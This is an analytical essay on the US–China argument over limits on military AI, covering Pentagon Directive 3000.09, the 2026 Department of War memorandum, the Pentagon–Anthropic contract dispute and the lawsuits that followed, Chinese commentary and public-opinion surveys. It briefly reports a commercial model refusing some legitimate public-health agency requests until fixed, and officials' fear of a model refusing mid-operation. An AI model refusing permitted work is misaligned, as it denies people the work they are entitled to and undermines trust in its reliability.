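# The US–China argument over guardrails on military AI

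## What is the argument about military AI guardrails?

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, and both are building it into their armed forces. People in both countries disagree about how far to limit that use. A guardrail is any limit on what a military may do with AI, whether set by law, policy, contract or the design of the system. American officials often resist guardrails, arguing that China would accept none. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that when more than 1,300 AI workers called for the United States to slow AI development, others, including some in the Trump administration, answered with an everyday form of this objection: "What about China?"

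The guardrails argument is the claim that one side's limits on military AI are futile or harmful if its rival has none. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how that will work. The agreement does not settle the argument, because people who make the argument already doubt such promises. Testing the argument requires specifying the use of AI and the kind of limit.

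### Four military uses

Armed forces use AI for many tasks, including office work, as Lonergan notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Four uses matter most to the dispute.

Decision support is AI that sorts intelligence, proposes targets or drafts plans for a person who decides. In Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran, US Central Command used the language model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System (Kane and Chaudhry, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, 2026).

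Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. Some analysts consider the Israeli Harpy an autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it. According to the US Congressional Research Service, the Harpy's maker describes it as fully autonomous, and Israel has exported it to several countries, including China.

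Nuclear command covers the systems through which leaders learn of a nuclear attack and order a launch. AI could catch false alarms in these systems by comparing readings from several sensors. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* of its 2021 report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up, favoured this use of AI but reserved the decision to launch for people. Luisa Rodriguez retells a story that shows why a person matters here. In 1983 a Soviet warning system told Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov that five American missiles were on their way. Protocol required him to pass on the alarm, but he did not, because he correctly judged it false, reasoning that a real attack would be far larger.

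In cyber operations, AI finds weaknesses in computer networks, either to repair them or to break in. Senior National Security Agency officials argued that patching the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model. Current and former officials also told The Philadelphia Inquirer about tests of whether Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks.

A rule written for one of these uses may not cover the others. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons, so a program that only recommends targets to a staff officer seems to fall outside it.

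### Approving, supervising and being absent

Officials describe the human role by where a person stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing.

With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, but under the directive it must be a specific one, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft rather than a model of tank. With a person on the loop, the weapon selects its own targets while an operator supervises and can stop the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A ship might defend itself this way against a salvo of missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. With the person out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets, and nobody needs to do anything after switching it on.

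Official US documents define "autonomous weapons" differently. The directive includes supervised weapons because they need no human input after activation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), summarising the same directive, equates autonomy with a human out of the loop and puts supervised weapons in a separate category. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore cover the ship's missile defence under the directive's definition but not under the primer's. Just Security, a journal of security law, complained in July 2026 that the term has "no settled meaning".

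American policy does not prohibit weapons that act with the human out of the loop, but it requires designs that let commanders "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet this standard by assessing an area, deciding to send a weapon there and taking care to respect the law of war, even if the weapon then chooses what to hit. Chinese officials use the phrase "human control", which means roughly that a person makes or can stop a decision to use force, but the two governments define it differently. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on military AI since 2019, and Brookings explains that they wrote parallel glossaries so that each team could tell what the other meant.

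Decision support raises a separate problem, because a person formally approves every strike, but their control is mostly nominal if they must clear a list of targets faster than anyone could check it. *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats this as the deeper question of how people keep control of a war that machines fight at their own speed.

### Four kinds of guardrail, and who can change them

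Laws are the hardest limits to remove. Changing a statute takes an act of Congress, normally with the president's signature. A treaty needs the consent of other states, and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva run by consensus, so one government can hold up a text. At the March 2026 session, delegations split sharply over a push by several states for binding language on human judgment and control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Congress has mostly asked for information. The Pentagon must tell it about changes to Directive 3000.09 and any waivers under it. But as of April 2026, Congress had not legislated on how the Pentagon uses AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense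 Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged it to do so in the next annual defence act.

A policy is a limit that a government department sets for itself and can rewrite. The leading American example, Directive 3000.09, requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and requires senior approval again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary can waive that review in case of "urgent military need". In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now also calls itself, went further in an AI strategy memorandum. It created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

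A contract binds the supplier and the military that buys from it, but they can agree to change its terms, and the military can buy from another supplier. The January memorandum required Pentagon contracts for AI services to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. This language lets the Pentagon use a supplier's AI for anything the law permits, whatever the supplier's own rules. Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which led to an open dispute with the Pentagon.

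Design limits are built into the system. Developers may train a commercial model to refuse certain requests, and engineers may build a weapon to break off an attack that it cannot finish within a set time and area. Whoever controls the software can change these limits, which may mean the company, the military or both. Policy and design limits overlap, since Directive 3000.09 is a policy that requires weapons to be designed to break off such attacks.

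These differences affect what "no guardrails" could mean. The memorandum calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Without those constraints, the Pentagon would still have to obey the law. "Any lawful use" therefore removes the supplier's veto and leaves the limits to Congress, treaties and the Pentagon's own rules. The remaining protection depends on how strict those limits are, and Congress has so far set few for AI models.

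### The argument as a set of premises

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, put the worry briefly at a defence forum in December 2025. According to the transcript, the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design*, he warned against an "asymmetry" with potential adversaries, in that "they have no guardrails" and use all the power of their AI tools. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

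1. The rival accepts no limits on its own military AI.
2. Limits cost military capability.
3. The lost capability matters in war.
4. Nobody can check the rival's promises, so an agreement would not restore the balance.
5. Therefore limits that bind only one side do harm.

Any one of the four premises can fail while the others stand.

A single limit that actually constrained the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, would refute the claim that China accepts no limits, as worded. NSCAI more cautiously found "little evidence" that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures. The claim may also be true of one use of AI and false of another. At the same forum, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that the adversary "has no rules on this, none". He was speaking of AI agents that break into American companies' systems, so his remark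 is not evidence about who authorises a missile strike.

Limits vary just as much in how far they weaken a military. The Cipher Brief quotes Michael on a planned space-based interceptor that would hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it releases decoys. Requiring a person to approve each shot could well make such a weapon too slow to work. Other limits do no harm or even help. Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* (2025) points out that discouraging users from killing people, as commercial models do, makes no sense in an army, but argues that a military will want many guardrails for its own protection. A targeting system that stops when its sensors give conflicting readings loses some speed but may spare friendly troops.

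Even a guardrail that reduces a military's capability may not matter in a war, because it may restrict something the military seldom does, can do by other means, or cannot yet do well. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon was not publicly known in April 2026 to be using any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon. A ban on that use would have ruled out a future option but, as far as is publicly known, no weapon in service. The value of that option depends on how soon the models become reliable enough and how long the military would need to catch up if it had waited.

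Verification means checking, without relying on trust, whether a party keeps a limit. In 2021, NSCAI called arms control of AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable". The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* quotes the commission's view that Russian or Chinese commitments to a ban "likely would be empty ones". Yet the commission also wanted Washington to seek pledges from Moscow and Beijing that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It conceded that nobody could verify these pledges but thought they could still be stabilising, because a state that is confident its rival has not automated its launch decisions has less reason to automate its own. Such pledges can be useful without verification when the states making them also fear automated launch decisions.

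The last step follows only if the military loss outweighs whatever good the limit does, a premise the list leaves out. Some guardrails serve purposes that have little to do with the rival. A rule against using AI for mass surveillance of Americans protects them whether or not the PLA observes a similar rule.

People also use the same words for two different conclusions. The weak one is that some limits put a government at a disadvantage when its rival does not share them, so it should weigh each limit before accepting it. The strong one is that it should accept no limits. Paparo's position is close to the weak one. He told the forum, "Don't lose human agency over the offensive operations", and wanted more reliance on machines the more defensive the task. The January memorandum leans toward the strong one, because it says to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning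 AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. But it also refers to lawful uses, so it does not go as far as rejecting all limits.

People often cite evidence for the weak conclusion as if it supported the strong one. The 90-second interceptor is a good reason to exempt some missile defences from case-by-case approval. Directive 3000.09 already makes a related exception, letting supervised weapons skip the senior review if they protect bases or crewed ships from sudden or massed attack. None of this helps a government decide whether to drop human approval for strikes on a city.

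### The counterargument, and the view from Beijing

Critics reply that unlimited use makes the danger worse because it alarms the rival, who speeds up in response, leaving both less safe. Scholars call this pattern a security dilemma. NSCAI opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but warned that their unchecked use risked unintended escalation. Discussing that warning in 2021, Just Security listed causes including unknown interactions between opposing systems and a pace of war that leaves less time to de-escalate.

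This reply also holds only if the rival responds to what the other side permits itself. If the PLA would build the same systems at the same speed whatever Washington did, American restraint would not slow it. The added danger must also outweigh any advantage the faster side gains.

A Chinese official could make the same guardrails argument about the United States. The official could say that the United States demands AI for any lawful use, declines to ban autonomous weapons and lets a deputy secretary waive the review of new ones. The official could add that limits would weaken the PLA in a war and that Beijing cannot check American promises, so Chinese restraint would do harm. Parts of this argument already appear in Chinese sources. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao of Tsinghua University writes that China sees American measures to win the "AI race" as an effort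 to contain it. In March 2026, after a question about American practice, defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin criticised the "unrestricted application of AI by the military". The ministry published his statement as *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("Military uses of AI must stay under human leadership and not run out of control").

Jiang did not conclude that China should drop its own limits. The English version of the statement commits China to the view that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. The Chinese version lacks that clause and states only that people must lead the military use of AI. An American who doubts Chinese restraint could cite this difference, and a Chinese sceptic of American restraint could cite senior Pentagon officials, who have said, according to the Congressional Research Service, that the United States may be compelled to develop fully autonomous weapons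 if its competitors do.

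## Who says restraint would help China, and what is their case?

The idea that the United States may have to adapt its rules to a rival's practice is about ten years old. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, said in 2016 that the Pentagon would not leave decisions to kill to machines, but that it might face a competitor more willing to do so and would then have to decide how best to compete. He expected this because, as he had argued a few months earlier, authoritarian governments see their own people as the weak link and so lean toward full automation, as Soviet planners had. His prediction was based on a type of government and is little evidence of what the PLA was actually building. One could also predict the reverse, since leaders who fear losing control of their officers may not want weapons that act on their own.

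Work later became vice chair of NSCAI, the commission that opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons in 2021. The commissioners based their argument less on rivals' intentions than on Washington's ability to verify compliance, because a ban that nobody can verify binds only the states that keep their word. They accepted other limits, holding that armed forces could use autonomous weapons lawfully if engineers had designed and tested them properly and a human commander or operator authorised their use.

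### The January 2026 memorandum

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, came closer to rejecting limits in general. In the Department of War memorandum of 9 January 2026, he argued that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that the force that learns and adopts fastest will win. He concluded that the Pentagon must accept the risks of "imperfect alignment" because moving too slowly is riskier.

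Hegseth therefore ordered that troops get the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and that the Pentagon make this a main criterion when it buys models. He told officials to remove obstacles in testing, certification and contracting, and to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He also started seven showcase projects, with first demonstrations due within six months. In one, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain runs from finding a target to striking it).

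The hurry is reasonable in part, because commercial models improve so quickly that one approved after a year of tests may be obsolete by the time a unit receives it, and a force that starts using new models early also learns earlier where they fail. But these are reasons to test faster, and Hegseth did not estimate either of the risks he compared. He also wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries. A leader can usually accept some delay, but how much depends on the size of its lead and the speed of its pursuer, and the memorandum gives neither.

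Hegseth wrote of "adversaries" and "the enemy" and never named China, but in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government reads his memorandum as part of a push to outpace China even where safeguards are not fully in place. Hegseth also did not claim that any adversary lacks limits, and his reasoning does not need that claim. If speed decides the outcome, a delay harms the United States as much against a rival with strict rules as against one with none, provided both move equally fast. The memorandum is therefore weak evidence for the first premise of the guardrails argument, that China accepts no limits.

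The order to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts needs a separate justification. A testing requirement slows a system down, but a ban on using AI for mass surveillance of Americans forbids one use and need not delay any other. To reject such a ban, an official has to show that the forbidden use is valuable or that the supplier should not be the one to forbid it. Under Secretary Emil Michael argued both in his dispute with Anthropic, and he explicitly mentioned China.

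### Michael's scenarios

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, during talks on putting Claude on the Pentagon's new department-wide AI platform, officials told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

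Michael tried to change the company's mind with three examples, which he retold on a podcast in March 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. The first was a Chinese hypersonic missile that the United States would have 90 seconds to respond to. Michael said a human operator might not be able to identify the target by eye, and that letting a machine respond would carry little risk because the engagement happens in space and the target is an incoming weapon. The second was a drone swarm. He had also raised it in February, when he asked what options a commander has if human reactions are too slow, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI* reported. In the third, a laser automatically shoots down incoming drones while soldiers sleep on a base, and Michael asked who could oppose that.

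By Michael's account, Anthropic did not oppose the first two, and offered one exception for the missile and another for the swarm. He replied that exceptions do not work, because he could not predict everything the Pentagon might use AI for over the next 20 years. He said the Pentagon then began to insist on all lawful uses. Anthropic has disputed parts of his version of the talks.

According to Michael, the two sides disagreed about uses nobody had thought of yet, not about the Chinese missile. His worry about those uses is fair, because a military plans years ahead and a commander under attack cannot stop to negotiate with a software company. Michael went further in a court declaration, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California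 found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

The parties could also have exempted a whole category, such as defence against incoming missiles and drones, instead of listing single exceptions or having no restriction. That would have covered all three of Michael's examples and left the restriction in place for attacks on people. If nobody can foresee 20 years of military AI, Congress has not foreseen it either, and "any lawful use" will permit things that no legislator considered.

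### Amodei's reply

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He also argued that such weapons lack the judgment of trained troops and need oversight that does not exist yet. He did not argue that China would restrain itself. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. As far as Amodei knew, Anthropic's two restrictions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude.

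This reply contradicts the premise that limits reduce capability. If a weapon often picks the wrong target, a military loses little by going without it, whatever the PLA does. But the reply weakens as the models improve. It also relies on Anthropic's judgment of its own product. Anthropic knows Claude's failures better than anyone, but Amodei's statement contains no error rates, and the Pentagon could answer that its own testers should decide when a system is ready.

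The refusal on surveillance has a different basis. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. That objection has little to do with China, and Michael's three scenarios don't apply to it.

Amodei also shares much of the Pentagon's view of China. In the same statement, he said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party and had pushed for strong controls on chip exports. Both men wanted the United States to stay ahead, but they disagreed about whether the two limits would hold it back.

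### Fear of a refusal in mid-operation

Michael had another concern, which would exist even if the United States had no rival. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir, the contractor that supplied Claude to the military, whether the raid had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a warning. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, quotes him asking what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one". Claude was then the only model of its kind cleared for classified work, so the Pentagon had no substitute.

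The California court's findings make a deliberate shutdown look unlikely. Once the Pentagon has installed Claude, Anthropic cannot alter it, switch it off or see what users ask it. The two restrictions were only contract terms. A refusal caused by a model's training is harder to rule out. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The military used a version built for national security work, and testers could look for such refusals before anyone relied on it. Michael's own remedy was to bring in several suppliers on identical terms, which addresses the dependence on one supplier whether or not any of them sets limits.

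### The designation and the courts

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. When it refused, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". That label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems, and officials had previously used it only for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth had also threatened to use emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since they treat Claude as both dangerous and essential.

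The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and the courts have split. On 27 August the California court struck down the designation under the narrower statute, finding that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them. It also noted that they had conceded Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that the company might change Claude's design to block authorised uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*).

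Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, Claude may not return to the Pentagon soon, because by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The judges were deciding questions of procurement law, free speech and fair procedure. They did not have to decide whether Anthropic's limits would have helped China, so their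 rulings are poor evidence either way.

### Whether to have limits, and who may set them

The dispute mixed the question of whether the military should accept a given limit with the question of whether a company may impose it.

Michael sounded more open to guardrails than his opponents often suggest. "We want guardrails," he told DefenseScoop in February, adding that they must suit military work. He pointed to existing surveillance law and the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. But he firmly objected to companies adding their own policies on top of the laws Congress passes and the regulations agencies write, which he called undemocratic. Hegseth drew the same distinction when he met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon's other vendors would never hold a veto over it.

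Many of the Pentagon's critics agree that companies should not set these rules. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, argues that Congress should draw the legal boundaries for AI in war, rather than leaving them to a company's terms of service. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) complains that contract negotiators are deciding whether AI may kill without human oversight, when legislatures and international forums should. Even Amodei conceded that private companies cannot go on deciding such matters in the long term, Fortune (2026) reported. He wanted Congress to act but noted that it is slow.

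People still disagree about what should happen until Congress acts. Michael's democratic argument is strong where Congress has made a choice, but much weaker where it has not dealt with the question. Amodei's example is that the government may buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. That mattered less when nobody could sift through them all, but AI can now assemble them into a picture of any person's life. Such surveillance may be lawful even though no legislator voted for it. A supplier that refuses to take part is filling a gap in the law, and one can think that it should not have that power and still think that the gap needs filling.

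The argument that guardrails help China bears only on whether to limit military AI, not on who should set the limits. If a limit on autonomous weapons would give China an advantage, it would do so whether Congress, Hegseth or Anthropic wrote it. An official who accepts a limit from Congress but rejects the same limit from a company is arguing about who has the authority to set it, and should not need to cite China.

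Some of Anthropic's defenders argued that the Pentagon's actions against the company hurt the US in its competition with China. Duffy noted that five major Chinese models had come out in about a month, most of them cheap and easy to adapt, while Washington was attacking one of its own leading companies. No Chinese AI firm carried the designation, so American contractors now faced more regulatory risk from using Claude than from using a Chinese model. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also thought the threats were counterproductive, given how hard China is pushing on AI. These critics focused on commercial strength and access to good models, and did not show that the PLA had gained anything in the field.

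### The case from Taiwan

Pei-Shiue Hsieh, an analyst at the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, a Taiwanese think tank, argued more forcefully than the Pentagon that guardrails would help China. In a commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, Hsieh says authoritarian states have an "asymmetric advantage" in military AI because ethical objections influence companies and politicians only in democracies. Hsieh cites as a precedent the treaty that barred the United States from deploying intermediate-range missiles on land while China, which was not a party, built up a large force of them.

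Hsieh then asks readers to imagine that Anthropic wins and the rest of Silicon Valley follows its example by withdrawing from defence work. American military AI stalls, and China gains an overwhelming lead, above all in autonomous weapons. Hsieh asks whether that world would be safer. Few critics of the Pentagon would say yes, and the worry is a practical one for people who live within range of the PLA's missiles.

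But the scenario is persuasive mostly because of its second step. Anthropic refused two uses and wanted to keep supplying the military for all others, and Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to SecurityWeek. An industry-wide walkout would do far more damage than a limit on autonomous weapons, so the harm from a walkout can't be used to judge the harm from such a limit. Hsieh also asserts, without giving evidence, that politicians in authoritarian states are "entirely unconstrained".

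A commenter on a Taiwanese stock-market forum made a narrower point that is harder to dismiss. If the PLA used the Chinese model DeepSeek, the commenter asked, would the company's founder dare to tell the army what it could and could not do with it? The founder probably would not. But this is a difference in who can set limits. An army whose suppliers cannot refuse may still bind itself with strict rules, or it may have none, and we could not tell which from the founder's silence.

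### How people in China used the dispute

Chinese commentators mostly treated the affair as an embarrassment for Washington. The US government had spent years warning that China would use AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing, and was now punishing a company for declining to help with either. According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese readers concluded that American talk of democratic AI is more about competition than principle.

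Anthropic got little sympathy from Chinese commentators either. In the same week that Hegseth summoned Amodei, the company accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude by training their own models on its answers. The technology site 36Kr suggested that Anthropic had timed the accusation to use fear of China in its contract dispute, which would mean that both sides in the dispute were using that fear. A more generous column on the news site Guancha argued that Amodei fears powerful AI in anyone's hands and so draws red lines for both governments.

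Others concluded that Beijing settled long ago that AI companies do not get to limit what the military does. The business site TMTPost wrote that idealists who balance between commerce and ethics are bound to end up under "the wheels of power". Rosen describes state-affiliated commentary that went further and presented the quarrel as proof that military-civil fusion, China's policy of tying private technology firms to the armed forces, gives the country an institutional advantage. This supports the forum commenter's suspicion about DeepSeek, but it does not show that the PLA lacks rules of its own.

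The defence ministry took a different position. In March, the month the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of its designation, Jiang Bin criticised "unrestricted" military AI and called for people to stay in charge. The foreign ministry attacked Amodei in September over an essay in which he called for curbs on China's AI. AP's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger".

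These people cited American practice to accuse the United States of hypocrisy, and none of them gave it as a reason for China to loosen its own limits. Their accusation is roughly the first premise of the guardrails argument without its conclusion. It is hard to say how far this reflects military thinking, because ChinaTalk drew on news sites and social media and quoted no PLA newspaper. The closest it comes to a strategic debate is a February 2025 article by the scholar Zhu Qichao in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. Zhu wrote that people are moving from being in the loop to supervising on the loop, and that keeping weapons within human ethics once they operate independently is a major challenge. ChinaTalk takes the article's publication in such an official newspaper as a sign that Beijing still considers the matter open. But a government can also have such articles printed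 for foreign readers, and it gains nothing by announcing that it intends to copy the Pentagon.

### Does the argument persuade the public?

Two American survey experiments, both older than the present dispute, tested whether mentioning a rival changes people's opinions. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz suspected that earlier polls had found wide opposition to autonomous weapons because they asked about the weapons without any context. He varied the circumstances described to respondents before they answered. Support for developing the weapons rose significantly when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Respondents also became much more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect American troops.

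That suggests the argument persuades the public, but Horowitz tested how respondents reacted to a rival that builds the weapons, not to the claim that a rival has no rules. His result therefore fits the race premise in Hegseth's memorandum better than the guardrails argument.

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Respondents read one of several short texts about a US–China AI race, then rated their agreement with two statements. The first was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made an arms race worse. The second was that the US should work hard with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people agreed weakly with both, and their answers to the two were almost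 uncorrelated, so many evidently saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. Those who had read about the risks of an arms race agreed significantly more with cooperation than with investment.

Zhang and Dafoe asked their respondents about cooperation, in which China would presumably do its part. They did not ask whether Americans would accept a limit that China had not agreed to, which is the kind of one-sided restraint Michael and Amodei were arguing about.

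## What limits do the United States and China already have?

The claim that rivals accept no limits has entered official American policy in a milder form. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, Donald Trump wrote that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He named no country and gave no example. Testing the claim requires reading both countries' rules, and the American ones are much easier to find. The Pentagon publishes its main rule on autonomous weapons in full. China has published much about the limits it wants all states to accept, but very little about what the PLA's own officers must do.

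### How Directive 3000.09 works

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve most new autonomous weapons before development. They check that the design meets the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its rule on breaking off attacks, and that the weapon has a testing plan and has had a preliminary legal review. A similar group reviews the weapon again before fielding, this time with test results.

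Since 2023, the review exemption for supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships has also covered those that defend drones and uncrewed vessels. Semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets an operator has picked, are also exempt from the review. The defensive exemptions cover strikes on equipment, such as incoming missiles, but not on people. Emil Michael's anti-drone laser would probably qualify as long as a soldier supervised it. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases, except for its legal part. The defence act for fiscal 2026, already law, includes a provision on these waivers, according to LawAI's *AI Governance in the FY26 NDAA*.

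The directive requires signatures and forbids no type of weapon, so much depends on the word "appropriate". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese study of American rules, cites the International Committee of the Red Cross's view that the word is flexible rather than one fixed standard for every situation. The study concedes that flexibility has a military rationale, because weapons, battlefields and risks differ. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was more critical. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) told the armed services committees that the standard is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. Both complaints are correct, but an undefined standard can still restrain people if three senior officials have to sign off on it. However, the Pentagon does not publish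 its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly those officials read the standard.

The directive's other weakness is that it leaves out decision support. According to Fudan University's account of a Senate hearing in May 2026, the Republican senator Joni Ernst worried that the military was joining AI targeting to autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had anticipated. Michael, testifying for the Pentagon, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating", citing more capable systems, a changing threat and lessons from the war with Iran. Ernst's concern would support tighter rules, but Michael's reasons could support tighter or looser ones.

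The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI do cover decision support, and they call for systems to be traceable, reliable and governable. But they don't require anything like the senior review, so no one has to certify that a targeting tool meets them before a staff officer starts using it.

### The order to rewrite it

In the June memorandum, Trump gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

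In his memorandum, Trump asked for the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to "take corrective action as needed". A system would meet that definition if a person approved each shot, and it might also do so if a person noticed a mistake and changed the settings before the next attack. The memorandum does not order the Pentagon to drop human judgment, but the phrase "human oversight" occurs only once, in the sentence about what competitors lack.

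The privacy group EPIC saw the memorandum as a retreat, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) called the assurances on rights lip service. "Retreat" fits the provisions on suppliers better than the ones on weapons. Trump told agencies to make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must also end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of at most a year. The memorandum keeps government guardrails in general terms. It forbids unlawful surveillance, makes commanders accountable and gives the intelligence and defence agencies 120 days to produce standard testing methods. It also announces a classified annex, so some of the American rules are secret too.

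Even a careful revision of the directive would have to settle what it covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the Pentagon's definitions instead of replacing them. An update might be enough for decision-support tools if it brought them within the directive's scope.

### Nuclear launch

American policy is firmer here, but most of it rests on documents that a president can replace. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warnings and advice a president relies on. The administration repeated the promise in October 2024, in a list of forbidden uses of AI that accompanied its National Security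 Memorandum 25.

Trump's June memorandum rescinds that earlier memorandum "and associated guidance", which on its face includes the list and, with it, the written nuclear prohibition. He probably did not intend to loosen the nuclear rule, since the new document never mentions nuclear weapons.

Congress set a weaker limit in the defence act for fiscal 2025, declaring that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This is a statement of policy, and violating it is not an offence. It also does not rule out using AI in early warning, where a false alarm could mislead a president who still formally makes the decision.

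### What the suppliers' contracts add

Both OpenAI and Google accepted the Pentagon's demand for lawful use and kept some wording about people.

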